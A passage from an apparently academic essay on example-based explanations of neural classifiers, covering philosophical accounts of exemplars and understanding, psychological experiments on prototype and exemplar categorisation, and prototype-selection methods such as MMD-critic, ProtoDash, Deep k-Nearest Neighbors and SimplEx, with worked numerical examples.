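That ranking rests on argument, and in at least one experiment lay participants did better with natural images than with synthetic ones. Mann herself says that an exemplar should emphasise the features that matter, play down the rest, make its scope clear, suit its purpose and use features that people can recognise in new images. A synthetic image may do well on the first two requirements but badly on the last, which may help explain the result.

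Scope is easy to neglect when displaying photographs. Mann mentions skin cancer classifiers whose training data came mostly from light-skinned people. Someone shown a clear example of "melanoma" also needs to know that it may not represent how the classifier behaves on darker skin. Some classes, such as "animal" or "fruit", may have no good exemplars because they are too varied for even several pictures to cover.

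### Can anyone make exemplars of a network's features?

Mann considers three objections to the feasibility of her exemplars. The first is that networks use features too alien for people to grasp, as adversarial examples suggest. These are images altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give the wrong label. Mann replies that people are not always so different. Some of these images also fool people who have to answer quickly, and in an experiment by Zhou and Firestone (2019), participants correctly predicted the network's wrong labels when they could choose from a short list. Researchers have also found units that respond to familiar things such as snow, houses and ovens, although not all units correspond to a human concept. Given these findings, the objection is not decisive, but choosing from a short list is much easier than predicting an output unaided. Mann concedes that if the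 features turn out to be unintelligible, exemplars will fail, probably along with every other kind of explanation.

The second objection starts from the philosopher Cameron Buckner's view that deep networks learn abstract representations, which leave out details such as size and pose. But any picture of a bird must show it in some pose. Mann answers that a picture that exemplifies having a beak must show the beak pointing somewhere, but viewers can disregard the direction if the stage setting makes clear that it is irrelevant. Ornithologists teach with particular birds all the time. This reply is convincing, and it gives a good reason to show several varied images, since a feature that changes from one picture to the next is more likely to be inert.

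The third objection is that nobody can pick or design an exemplar without already knowing which features matter, so exemplars presuppose the understanding they are supposed to provide. Mann distinguishes examples that convey what someone already knows from examples that are a source of new knowledge, such as the air from the mine. She cites work by Cammarata and colleagues (2020) as evidence for the second kind. They analysed about 10,000 neurons of an image network and generated pictures of what each responded to most strongly, without having to know beforehand what that was.

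Her reply works for generated images, because the optimisation removes much of what the network does not use. It works less well for training images. A program can retrieve three photographs of robins without anyone knowing what the network uses, but the result is only a sample. To turn it into an exemplar, someone has to discover through another test that the watermark matters, and then highlight it or choose a contrast that reveals it.

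### Understanding as success in use

Mann's first premise ties understanding to the ability to judge new cases, while Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, ties it to a wider range of successes. He thinks the field should stop calling its outputs explanations, because they do not meet the standards of scientific explanation, and should ask whether they help people understand. He borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt to show that understanding is more than having the right answer. A student may know that rising CO₂ causes global warming without understanding why. To understand, she needs a model of the climate that includes the greenhouse effect, so that she can connect the cause to the result.

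On this account, people show that they understand a system by what they can do with it. They can say what would have happened if the input had been different, repair the system, profit from it or game it. Researchers can observe these abilities, so they can test understanding without relying on people's feeling that they understand. The tests differ with the user, because a developer and a loan applicant need to do different things.

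Páez favours surrogate models, such as a small decision tree that approximates a large network. A user can follow another branch of the tree to see how a different input would have fared. The tree does not describe the network accurately, but it can be, in Elgin's phrase, "true enough" for the purpose. Páez is more sceptical of methods that explain one output at a time. In his view, they can show users which features affected a prediction but not why those features were relevant. He cites a study in which heatmaps helped people very little to predict a network's outputs on new images.

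Páez mentions prototypes, similar cases and influential cases only briefly, and grants that their results are easier to understand when the data are in a form people can read. By his standard, though, a display of cases is at a disadvantage. A decision tree shows how the features combine, while someone looking at three photographs has to work out both what the features are and how they combine. But if users who see examples go on to use the model successfully, then on his account they understand it.

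The choice of tasks therefore matters a lot. The viewer with the watermarked robins scores 96 out of 100 on ordinary images, but she would fail if the test contained equal numbers of the four kinds of image. She would also fail if asked to repair the classifier, since she might collect more pictures of red breasts.

### Useful falsehoods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends explanations that describe a model inaccurately. Critics call post hoc explanations mere rationalisations because the simple model that produces the explanation performs a different computation from the original model and sometimes gives a different output. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that they prevent understanding, since scientific models have the same faults. People still learn from the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they did not interact, and from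 a well-known model of why vampire bats share food, which assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

His main case is LIME, a method that explains a single output. It makes many altered versions of the input, for instance by greying out parts of a picture, and records how the original model classifies each one. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original input. The linear model shows which parts mattered. In one demonstration, LIME showed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

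Fleisher thinks this kind of inaccuracy is useful because it makes the explanation simple enough to follow, flags what made no important difference (LIME greys it out), and focuses attention on the pattern the user cares about. The underlying reason, according to the abstract of another essay by Elgin, is that exemplification is selective, so an example can differ from what it represents in every respect it does not exemplify. A field-guide drawing can teach people to recognise robins although no robin looks exactly like it.

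Fleisher lists prototype methods among the approaches his defence concerns but does not discuss them, so it is unclear whether the defence extends to examples. A nearest-case display is simple, and it could count as an idealisation, since it presents the network as if it compared the input with a few stored cases. But an ordinary photograph has no marking to show which features matter. The watermark, the lawn and the breast all appear as they did in the training data. The choice of cases may direct attention to one part of the model's behaviour without showing what pattern holds there. Cropping or highlighting would supply what is missing, so Fleisher's defence seems to cover examples only when they come with the kind of stage setting that Mann recommends.

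Simplicity alone does not justify an explanation model, because a simple model can also be false. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *True Enough* expects traditional philosophers to raise a similar objection to Elgin, asking how anyone can assess an inquiry if truth is not the standard. Fleisher would judge explanation models as scientists judge their own models, by criteria such as how well they fit the evidence and predict new results. He admits that current methods do not always meet these criteria. Two methods may name different features as the most important for the same output, and some fail when an adversary tries to fool them. He claims that nothing rules out success in principle, which is compatible with current methods failing often.

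Fleisher and Páez disagree about how much a single-output explanation can give. On Fleisher's view, a loan applicant who learns that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision has grasped a pattern she can use. Páez would say that she knows how to change the output but does not understand why it changes. The disagreement matters less for explanations by example, because an unannotated photograph gives the viewer neither the pattern nor the reason.

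### Explanations that could turn out wrong

A plausible reading of the photographs an explanation method presents is only a hypothesis. Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, argue that people should test explanations drawn from such methods like scientific ones, by deriving predictions that could fail. Otherwise they risk "just so stories", critics' name for evolutionary accounts that could explain any trait as useful and so could never be shown to be wrong.

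Boge and Mosig illustrate the danger with scurvy. The British navy began giving sailors lemons in 1797. The remedy worked, but for more than a century it sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective, and so did replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Chemists found the explanation in 1933, when they identified vitamin C. In Elgin's terms, the navy had a good example of a cure but did not know which of its features mattered, so people expected limes to work because they are citrus fruit too.

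To say when evidence favours one explanation over another, Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from the philosopher Jonah Schupbach. If H is a hypothesis, E a new piece of evidence and B everything known already, then

power = [P(H | E, B) − P(H | not E, B)] / [P(H | E, B) + P(H | not E, B)].

The value is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E. In a good test, the rival hypotheses both fit the old evidence, but one scores close to 1 on the new evidence and the other close to −1.

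In the robin case, suppose the three photographs leave the viewer evenly divided over whether the classifier uses the red breast or the watermark. She then paints out the watermark in one photograph. Say the output has a 95% chance of changing if the classifier uses the watermark and a 5% chance if it uses the breast. She should then be 95% confident in the watermark hypothesis if the output changes, and 5% confident if it doesn't. The watermark hypothesis therefore has an explanatory power of (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 for a change in the output, and the breast hypothesis has −0.9.

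If she looks at a fourth watermarked robin instead, both hypotheses predict the same output with the same probability, so she stays at 50% whatever the classifier does. The power of each hypothesis is (0.5 − 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0. A display that retrieves similar images from the predicted class mostly provides this kind of evidence. It can suggest a hypothesis, but she needs an altered or contrasting image to test it.

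Boge and Mosig are especially concerned with explanations of the phenomena that the data record. Painting out a watermark tests a claim about the classifier. But a researcher who inferred from tumour images that some visible structure drives the disease would need a new experiment on tumours, because more images from the same experiment might share its peculiarities.

Some people ask for an explanation for another purpose. Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, distinguishes an explanation's immediate aim from its ultimate aim, and suggests that in medical practice the ultimate aim may be to get patients' consent to the most reliable treatment. He cites a conference where attendees were asked to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% risk of death and a robot with a 2% risk but unknown workings. All but one chose the human. Pictures of earlier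 patients who did well might have changed some minds without helping anyone predict when the robot would fail.

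## Psychological experiments on classifying by similarity

Designers of example-based explanations often argue that people already classify things by comparing them with familiar cases, and so should find explanations in the same form easy to follow. The evidence that people classify this way comes largely from laboratory experiments in which participants learned unfamiliar categories, and psychologists disagree about what the participants were comparing.

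### Averages that nobody had seen

Michael Posner and Steven Keele ran the classic dot-pattern experiments in the late 1960s. In this kind of study, the experimenter scatters nine dots on a grid to make a prototype, then moves each dot a little to make distorted versions. Participants learn to sort the distorted versions by prototype, without being shown the prototypes. Later they classify the patterns they practised, some new distortions and the prototypes.

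In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) review research showing that people classify the unseen prototype almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they practised, and better than other new patterns. If several days pass before the test, people also forget more about the practised patterns than about the prototype. Posner and Keele proposed that people form an impression of each category's average and compare new patterns with it. On this account, people also use memories of particular patterns, but these fade faster than the impression of the average.

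Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975) asked people to list the features of members of everyday categories. *Bridging the Gap between Similarity and Causality* (Bloch-Mullins 2018) describes the results. People rated a member as a better example of its category if it shared many features with the other members. They also classified such members more quickly and were more likely to count them as belonging to the category. Robins are better examples of birds than penguins are because they fly, as most birds do.

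These findings fit the idea of a stored average, but they don't establish it. The prototype of a set of dot patterns is close to many patterns in the set, so it would also seem familiar to someone who remembered only the practised patterns. Medin and Schaffer show that memory for individual cases can also explain forgetting, if stored cases become harder to tell apart over time. In one of their illustrations, a practised pattern and a new one both start at about 90% correct, then the practised one falls to about 65% and the new one only to 69%. The practised pattern loses more because it had benefited from an exact match in memory. Robert Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, explored the same approach to typicality ratings, treating them as a sum of similarities to stored cases.

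### Stored cases against averages

Comparing an item with category averages usually gives the same answer as comparing it with stored cases, so Medin and Schaffer constructed categories for which the two methods give different answers. In their second experiment, 32 people learned to sort nine cards showing geometric shapes. The cards varied in colour, form, size and number of shapes, with two possible values for each feature, written here as 1 and 0. Category A contained the cards 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101 and 0111, and category B contained 1100, 0110, 0001 and 0000. Participants guessed the category of each card, heard whether they were right, and went through the set up to 16 times.

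The most common value of every feature in category A is 1, so its average card is 1111. If people compare cards with each category's average, they should find 1110 at least as easy to learn as 1010, however much weight they give each feature. But 1110 differs by only one feature from two cards in the other category, while 1010 differs from every card in that category by at least two.

| Card | Features shared with A's average | A cards one feature away | B cards one feature away | Mean errors in learning |
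|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.9 |
| 1010 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3.3 |

Participants made fewer errors on 1010, the card further from the average. Medin and Schaffer had predicted this from their "context theory", in which an item brings to mind the stored cases that resemble it. Each mismatched feature multiplies the similarity by a number between 0 and 1, so one large difference can outweigh many likenesses, as when people see that a mannequin is not a person. The probability of answering A is the item's total similarity to the stored A cases divided by its total similarity to all stored cases. With a multiplier of 0.15 for every feature, close to the values Medin and Schaffer fitted, the predicted probability is 80% for 1110 and 95% for 1010. In the test after training, participants assigned 1110 to A 78% of the time and 1010 to A 88% of the time, although the difference in ratings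 between the two cards was not statistically reliable.

A third experiment used the same design with schematic faces. Mean errors were 5.5 for the face closer to the average and 4.2 for the other, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 of 32 participants who mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to the face further from the average. However, a model that added up evidence from separate features, as a comparison with averages does, fitted the final classifications almost as well as the context theory, with a rank correlation with participants' choices of 0.89 compared with 0.92. Medin and Schaffer describe such differences in fit as generally small.

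The errors on the two cards are good evidence that people do not rely only on averages. They are weaker evidence that people ordinarily classify by remembering cases, since nine cards repeated up to 16 times are unusually easy to memorise. In the second experiment, participants also called 87% of the new cards "old", so if stored cases guided their answers, they may not have been able to say which ones. Nickles raised a similar doubt about whether experts keep the exemplars they learned from.

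Later researchers looked for other ways to separate the two accounts. *Distinguishing Prototype-Based and Exemplar-Based Processes in Dot-Pattern Category Learning* used people's ratings of how similar pairs of dot patterns looked. If people compare a pattern with a central prototype, typicality falls steeply with distance from the centre, but if they compare it with the training patterns around the prototype, typicality stays nearly flat. According to Bloch-Mullins, a growing number of authors think that each account explains only some of the findings.

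### The generalized context model

Nosofsky extended the context theory to features that vary continuously, such as length or brightness. In his generalized context model, the similarity between an item x and a stored case z is exp(−c d), where d is the distance between them and c sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The probability of putting x in class A is

P(A | x) = Σ exp(−c d(x, a)) / Σ exp(−c d(x, z)),

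where the upper sum runs over the stored cases a in class A, and the lower sum over all stored cases z. If distances add up across features, similarities multiply, because exp(−c(p + q)) = exp(−cp) × exp(−cq). This preserves Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule.

Suppose an item lies at 0 on a single scale, with c = 1. Class A has stored cases at −1 and 5, and class B has two stored cases, both at −1.8.

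- A's total similarity is exp(−1) + exp(−5) = 0.368 + 0.007 = 0.375.
- B's total similarity is 2 × exp(−1.8) = 0.331.
- The probability of A is 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.331) = 0.53.

If a person stored only the class averages, A would be at 2 and B at −1.8. The similarities would be exp(−2) = 0.135 and exp(−1.8) = 0.165, and the probability of B would be 0.165 / 0.300 = 0.55. The distant A case causes the reversal because it moves A's average from −1 to 2, even though it contributes less than 2% of A's total similarity.

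The answer also depends on c. With c = 0.5, similarity falls more slowly with distance, so the two B cases together outweigh the single close A case. The probability of B is then 0.54. With a very large c, only the closest case matters, and the model behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule. Psychologists estimate c from people's choices, so a good fit describes how those people compared those items, not how similar the items are in themselves.

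### Similar in what respect?

Medin and Schaffer chose the four features in which their cards differed. Outside the laboratory, nobody supplies a list of features to compare, and Goodman thought similarity means very little without one. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argues that any two things share some property, so similarity cannot mean sharing at least one. Counting shared properties does not help either. If having a property just means belonging to some class of things, every pair in a universe of n things shares exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so all pairs are equally similar.

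Weighing the important properties would make more sense, but importance changes with the person and the occasion. Goodman imagines three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with red. The colourless two look most alike, but one of them contains hydrochloric acid, and the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. To a thirsty person who knows this, the red liquid is more like the drinkable colourless one. Naming the relevant respect removes the ambiguity but makes the word "similar" redundant, since "similar in being drinkable" only means that both liquids are drinkable.

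The claim that people classify by similarity is hard to refute if similarity can mean almost anything. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) shows how to redescribe any rule as a measure of similarity, by treating two items as identical when the rule gives them the same output and as completely different otherwise. Hahn and Chater recommend a narrower definition, in which a person follows a rule if an item must match a stored condition exactly and the condition leaves out most of the item's details. The person classifies by similarity if the match can be partial and the stored case is as detailed as the item. They think much of the psychological evidence is less conclusive by this standard than researchers assumed, but that several lines of evidence together could still be persuasive.

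*Similarity After Goodman* (2011) argues that Goodman's criticism contains insights but does not justify abandoning similarity, since psychologists have developed precise models of it. The generalized context model supports this reply, because experiments can prove its predictions wrong once researchers have fixed the features and estimated the sensitivity parameter c. However, the model does not explain why people attend to those features.

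Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin took up that question in 1985. They observed that a list of what plums and lawnmowers have in common could go on forever, since both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on. In their view, people use background theories of how things work to select which attributes to compare. The similarity people see among a category's members may then result from how they already understand the category, rather than explain why they group those members together.

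Bloch-Mullins reviews evidence that knowledge and goals affect judgments of similarity. Lawrence Barsalou found that people rated pairs of objects as more similar after they saw a category name such as "things that can float". Woo-kyoung Ahn and colleagues found that people gave more weight to causally fundamental features than to superficial ones, both when judging similarity and when classifying. Theory need not be the only influence, since Kuhn's Johnny learned which features of waterfowl mattered from his father's corrections. But theory probably does influence a doctor comparing two scans, who may give most weight to the features she thinks cause or reveal disease.

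### From human categories to explanations of a machine

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that prototypes suit the way people think. Citing Rosch, they write that people classify an object by comparing it with a "mental centroid", a representative of the category's central tendency. Users should therefore be able to grasp a prototype quickly and intuitively, and save slower analysis for outputs that look wrong. The paper is mainly about models that use tables of data, such as a loan applicant's income and debts. Nobody can take in a table row with 500 columns at a glance, so they prefer prototypes that cover only a few related features.

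Rosch's results support a weaker premise than this, that people find some members of a category more typical than others, which stored cases could also explain. If people compare new items with an average, a typical case is a natural thing to show them as an explanation, but if they rely on close matches, one typical case may leave out the cases they would have used. In the example with c = 1, someone who saw only the class averages would lean towards B, although the stored cases favour A.

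Participants in these experiments learned to classify for themselves, whereas the user of a classifier has to work out how something else classifies. Even a settled theory of human categories would not explain how people do that. One of Medin and Schaffer's tests comes fairly close to the user's position. At the end of the first experiment, the experimenter laid out six training cards in two labelled groups and asked which group each of six new cards went with. People judged more decisively when a new card closely resembled two cards in one group and none in the other than when it closely resembled one card in each. This suggests that people readily use visible cases to classify something new. But the new cards had no right answers, so the experimenter gave no feedback. A user's prediction of a classifier's output does have a right answer, which depends on the classifier's measure of similarity.

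People can give features unequal weight when judging similarity, even in very simple pictures. Medin and Schaffer suspected that participants in the first experiment normally paid little attention to a shape's position on the card, although position was as informative as the other features. If a classifier gave all four features equal weight, a person could disagree with it about which cards were most alike. In the generalized context model, a smaller difference can also lead to disagreement. If a classifier uses c = 1 and outputs A for the item at 0, a person whose similarity judgments correspond to c = 0.5 could see all four stored cases, with their correct labels and positions, and still expect B.

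Karolczak and Stefanowski note that standard distances often fail to capture which cases a model treats alike, and recommend computing similarity from the network's internal states. This should make the chosen examples more faithful to the model, but it would not make users' judgements of similarity match the network's measure. Researchers would have to compare people's judgements with the network's distances for the same inputs to find out how far they agree.

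Karolczak and Stefanowski also argue that when the model's prototype clashes with the user's own idea of a typical case, she will stop relying on intuition and examine the output. They liken this to "cognitive forcing functions", interventions that interrupt quick judgements, which Buçinca and colleagues found could reduce over-reliance. However, Karolczak and Stefanowski do not test whether a prototype that happens to look odd has the same effect as an intervention designed to interrupt people. They concede that claims about cognitive benefits "remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings."

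The expectation is most plausible when the features have names. In one of their examples, a model predicts financial risk from a range of applicant ID numbers combined with a time of day. Anyone who reads that prototype can see that something is wrong. The watermarked robins would cause no such clash, because they match the viewer's idea of a robin. A clash could also mislead her if the model has found a real pattern and her idea of a typical case is mistaken. Experiments that show people examples beside wrong predictions test the claim about scrutiny more directly than studies of cards or dots do.

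## Choosing representative and nearest cases

Medin and Schaffer could show their participants every card in a category, but a classifier may have thousands of training cases, so a program that explains it by example has to choose a few. Some methods select cases that together represent a class or a dataset, and others select the cases nearest to one input. Many have mathematical guarantees, but these often concern how well the cases fit the data rather than how well they explain the classifier.

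### Covering a class with a few cases

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, wanted to give specialists a short list of cases that conveys what a large labelled dataset contains. They draw a ball of fixed radius ε around each candidate prototype and count the training cases inside it as covered. A good set of prototypes for a class covers as many of that class's cases as possible, covers few cases of other classes, and is small. The method therefore looks for the set with the lowest total of

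(own-class cases left uncovered) + (times a prototype covers a case of another class) + λ × (number of prototypes),

where λ is the cost of adding a prototype.

Suppose a class has cases at 0, 1, 2 and 10 on a line, with ε = 1.5 and λ = 0.25. A prototype at 1 covers 0, 1 and 2 and lowers the total by 3 − 0.25 = 2.75. A second prototype at 10 covers only the case there but still lowers the total by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the method adds it. If a case of another class lay at 9, the prototype at 10 would cover that case too and raise the total by 0.25, so the method would leave 10 without a prototype.

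Choosing the prototypes is a version of the set cover problem, for which nobody expects to find a fast algorithm that always gives the best answer. Bien and Tibshirani describe two approximate algorithms. One solves an easier problem, in which a case can be a fraction of a prototype, and then rounds the fractions at random. Its total is at most 2 log N times the best possible, where N is the size of the class, or about 14 times for 1,000 cases. They prefer the other, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds whichever prototype lowers the total most. They state no such bound for it, but it is simpler to compute and puts the prototypes in a natural order.

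They tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from American postal codes. The most accurate set had 3,372 prototypes. Giving each test image the class of its nearest prototype misclassified 2.49% of test images, compared with 3.09% when they used every training case. The set included only 7 of the 1,005 ones but 661 of the 731 twos, because people write ones much more alike than twos. However, 3,372 images are too many for a person to study. After the first 458, each new prototype covered only one additional training image, itself.

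### Matching the whole dataset

Covering treats a case as either near a prototype or not. MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) introduced in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, uses degrees of similarity instead. A function called a kernel, written k(x, y), gives the similarity of two cases. The method then compares the whole dataset with the chosen prototypes using the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For n cases x and m prototypes z,

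MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which the choice of prototypes doesn't affect. The middle term rewards prototypes for resembling the data, and the last penalises them for resembling one another. A greedy search starts with no prototypes and at each step adds the case that makes MMD² smallest.

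With the cases 0, 1, 2 and 10 and the kernel exp(−|x − y|), the first step looks like this.

| Candidate | Average similarity to the four cases | MMD² with this case alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.376 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.434 | 0.491 |
| 2 | 0.376 | 0.607 |
| 10 | 0.250 | 0.859 |

The first prototype is 1. A viewer who saw only this case would not know that the data include anything like 10, so MMD-critic also looks for criticisms. It finds them with the witness function,

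f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ),

which is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had used this function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents data. It is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. With 1 as the only prototype, f is about 0.25 at 10 and 0.008 at 0 and 2, so 10 is the criticism.

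To choose several criticisms, the method adds up the sizes of their witness values, then adds a bonus for variety, the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. If the kernel gives every case a similarity of 1 to itself, the bonus for two criticisms with similarity s is log(1 − s²). This is 0 when they are unrelated and falls without limit as they become identical, so the method avoids choosing near-duplicates.

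Whether a case counts as a prototype or a criticism can depend on how many prototypes the user asks for. In the example, one more step of the greedy search adds 10 as the next prototype. The witness function is then about 0.19 at both 0 and 2, and one of them becomes the criticism, although both are close to the prototype at 1.

*Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) finds that the witness function measures "support for a coherent distributional departure, not isolated improbability," so a criticism is not simply the strangest case in the data. In the example, 10 scores highly because it makes up a quarter of the data. If it were one case in 1,000, its witness value would be about 0.001, and a slightly under-represented group elsewhere could easily score higher. A doctor could not rely on criticisms to identify a disease that occurs once in the training data.

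### What the guarantees cover

Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for the greedy search using a score J, defined as the first term of the formula minus MMD². A smaller discrepancy gives a larger J, and J is 0 when there are no prototypes. A theorem from 1978 applies if adding a prototype never lowers J and if each addition helps less as the set grows, a property called submodularity. The greedy search then reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best J possible with the same number of prototypes.

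The proof puts conditions on the kernel. Similarities must not be negative, every case must have the same similarity k* to itself, and the similarity of two different cases must be at most

k* / (n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

For four cases the limit is 1/85, or about 0.012, but the similarity of 0 and 1 in the example is 0.37. For 1,000 cases the limit is about one billionth. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) notes that a sufficiently narrow kernel meets the conditions for any fixed number of cases, but asks what happens when that number is very large. The kernel must then be so narrow that every case has almost no similarity to any other, which leaves little point in choosing representatives.

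Adding the first prototype can lower J, even for kernels that meet the conditions. With four nearly unrelated cases, a single prototype gives J ≈ 2/4 − 1 = −0.5, compared with 0 for no prototypes. The 63% guarantee can therefore apply at most to the improvement after the first prototype. The search can still work well. In the example, it picks 1 and then 10, and no other pair has a lower MMD².

Later methods have better guarantees. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. In the example, 1 gets a weight of 0.43 and 10 gets 0.25, so a viewer can see that 10 represents less of the data. Because a useless case can get a weight of zero, adding a case never makes the match worse. The kernel needs only to be symmetric and positive definite, as exp(−|x − y|) is. The drawback is that the benefit of an addition does not always shrink as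 the set grows, so the problem is only approximately submodular. A greedy search reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value, where γ measures how close the problem is to being submodular. That is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5, but the paper's proven lower limit for γ approaches zero if the data contain near-duplicates. The ProtoDash algorithm itself is faster than this greedy search but has a slightly weaker bound. *SPOT* also weights its prototypes, but it measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that would turn one distribution into the other, and proves the 63% bound for that measure.

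*Performance analysis of greedy algorithms for minimising a Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Pronzato, 2021) gives an upper bound on the MMD itself. With suitable weights, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of selected cases, so doubling m halves the bound. Pronzato's numerical examples suggest that even this bound is too pessimistic.

All these bounds concern how well the prototypes match the data under the chosen kernel. Two sets of prototypes can match equally well and still give a viewer different impressions. The pairs {1, 10} and {0, 2} have exactly the same MMD², about 0.175, but only {1, 10} shows that the data contain a case far from the others.

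### Summaries of the data and explanations of the model

Bien and Tibshirani's method requires labelled cases and a distance, and MMD-critic requires cases and a kernel. Neither requires a classifier. If a developer trained two classifiers on the same robin photographs, and one relied on the watermark and the other on the red breast, prototypes chosen by comparing pixels would be the same for both. They would summarise the photographs but could not explain why the classifiers disagree. To explain a classifier, a method has to select cases using the classifier's output or internal representation.

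The simplest way to make prototypes reflect the classifier is to group images by its output instead of their true labels. Prototypes for "images that the classifier calls robins" could then include a watermarked sparrow, which would never appear among prototypes for actual robins. However, the output determines only the groups, and how typical an image is of its group still depends on the kernel. If the kernel compares latent vectors, the choice of prototypes also reflects how the model arranges the images. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018), whose authors include the three developers of MMD-critic, presents a method for finding the training examples most responsible for a set of predictions. Fisher kernels compare examples by how each would change the model's parameters, so the method is closely related to influence functions.

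The latent vectors have to come from the model being explained. In an experiment that Jitkrittum reproduces from the MMD-critic paper, the kernel compared dog photographs using 2,048-number vectors from a trained image network. The criticisms included dogs in costumes and a black-and-white picture. These criticisms show something about how that network arranges dog photographs, but another classifier might arrange them differently.

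The same problem can arise when developers retrieve cases with a large pretrained encoder, a network that turns images or text into latent vectors for many uses. If the classifier is a small final layer on top of the encoder, the two share a latent space, so neighbours in that space are evidence about the classifier. But a separate encoder may retrieve a convincing set of robins when the classifier actually relies on watermarks. A better encoder could make this mistake harder to notice, because the cases it retrieves would look more sensible to people.

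### Neighbours inside a network

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel introduced in 2018, searches for similar training cases at every layer of a network. To test the label "robin" for a photograph, the method finds the k training cases with the closest latent vectors at each layer and counts how many have a different label. It adds up the counts and compares the total with the totals for labelled cases held back from training. If few of the held-back cases have a total at least as high, "robin" has little support. The method can output the label with the most support, in which case the neighbours determine the decision. If developers instead keep the network's original output and show the neighbours beside it, the explanation is post hoc.

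Searching at several layers also shows how much the neighbours depend on the choice of layer, since each layer is a different stage of the network's computation. An early layer might match the photograph with others that have green backgrounds, while the last hidden layer might match it with others that the network will classify as robins. Neighbours from the last hidden layer are closest to the decision, but a viewer may learn the least from them about how the network reached it.

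The choice of metric can also change which cases are chosen. Suppose the input's latent vector is (1, 1) and two training cases have the vectors (3, 3) and (1, 0). Their straight-line distances from the input are 2.83 and 1, so (1, 0) is nearer. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so by that measure (3, 3) is nearer because it points in the same direction as the input. Hanawa and colleagues found that both measures pass the randomisation test at the last hidden layer, so that test cannot be used to choose between them.

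Straight-line distance in that layer does guarantee that inputs close enough to a case get the same class. The final layer of a typical classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant, so the lead of class X over class Y is w·h + b, where h is the latent vector. For two inputs a distance r apart, the leads can differ by at most ‖w‖r, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. If X leads by 4 and ‖w‖ = 2, every input closer than 2 also gets a higher score for X than for Y. Repeating the calculation for each rival class and taking the smallest distance gives the range of the guarantee. Within that range, "it lies close to this case" is enough to explain why an input gets the same class. Near a boundary between classes the lead is small, so the range is small too.

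#### Twin systems

Eoin Kenny and Mark Keane developed twin systems, which pair a neural network with a nearest-neighbour program that explains it. As Poché and Hervier describe, the program calculates how much each feature of the input and of every training case contributed to the network's output, for example by multiplying the feature's value by the output's sensitivity to it. It then searches for the training cases whose contributions are most similar to the input's.

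This resolves the contradiction in the earlier example. The model there outputs Y whenever the first number exceeds 6, so it assigns (5, 5) to X even though the nearest case, B at (7, 5), is a Y. If we write the model's score as x₁ − 6, the contributions are (5, 0) for the input, (5, 0) for A and (7, 0) for B. The twin therefore returns A, which the model also assigns to X. But a viewer who sees A at (5, 8) cannot tell that the model does not use the second number unless the display also shows the contributions.

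The retrieved cases can only be as faithful as the feature contributions used to find them. Kenny and Keane tried three ways of calculating these contributions. Poché and Hervier mention doubts about whether feature attribution captures what happens inside a deep network at all.

#### Mixtures of cases

An input may lie between several cases without being very close to any of them. SimplEx, which Jonathan Crabbé and colleagues introduced in 2021, describes the input's latent vector as a weighted mixture of vectors from a set of reference cases, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If three reference cases have the vectors (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), an input at (2, 1) is a mixture of 25% of the first, 50% of the second and 25% of the third. A nearest-neighbour search would rank (0, 0) and (4, 0) as equally close and would include (0, 4) only if it returned all three cases.

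If the final layer computes weighted sums and the mixture reproduces the input, the input's class scores are exactly the same mixture of the reference cases' scores, which links the explanation strongly to the model. The closest mixture of these three cases to an input at (5, 5) is (2, 2), which is 4.24 away, so a display should also report the distance between the mixture and the input. More than one mixture may reproduce the same input. If the set included a case at (2, 2), then 50% of that case with 25% each of (0, 0) and (4, 0) would also give (2, 1), so a viewer could get two different exact explanations of the same input.

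#### Saying what the similarity consists of

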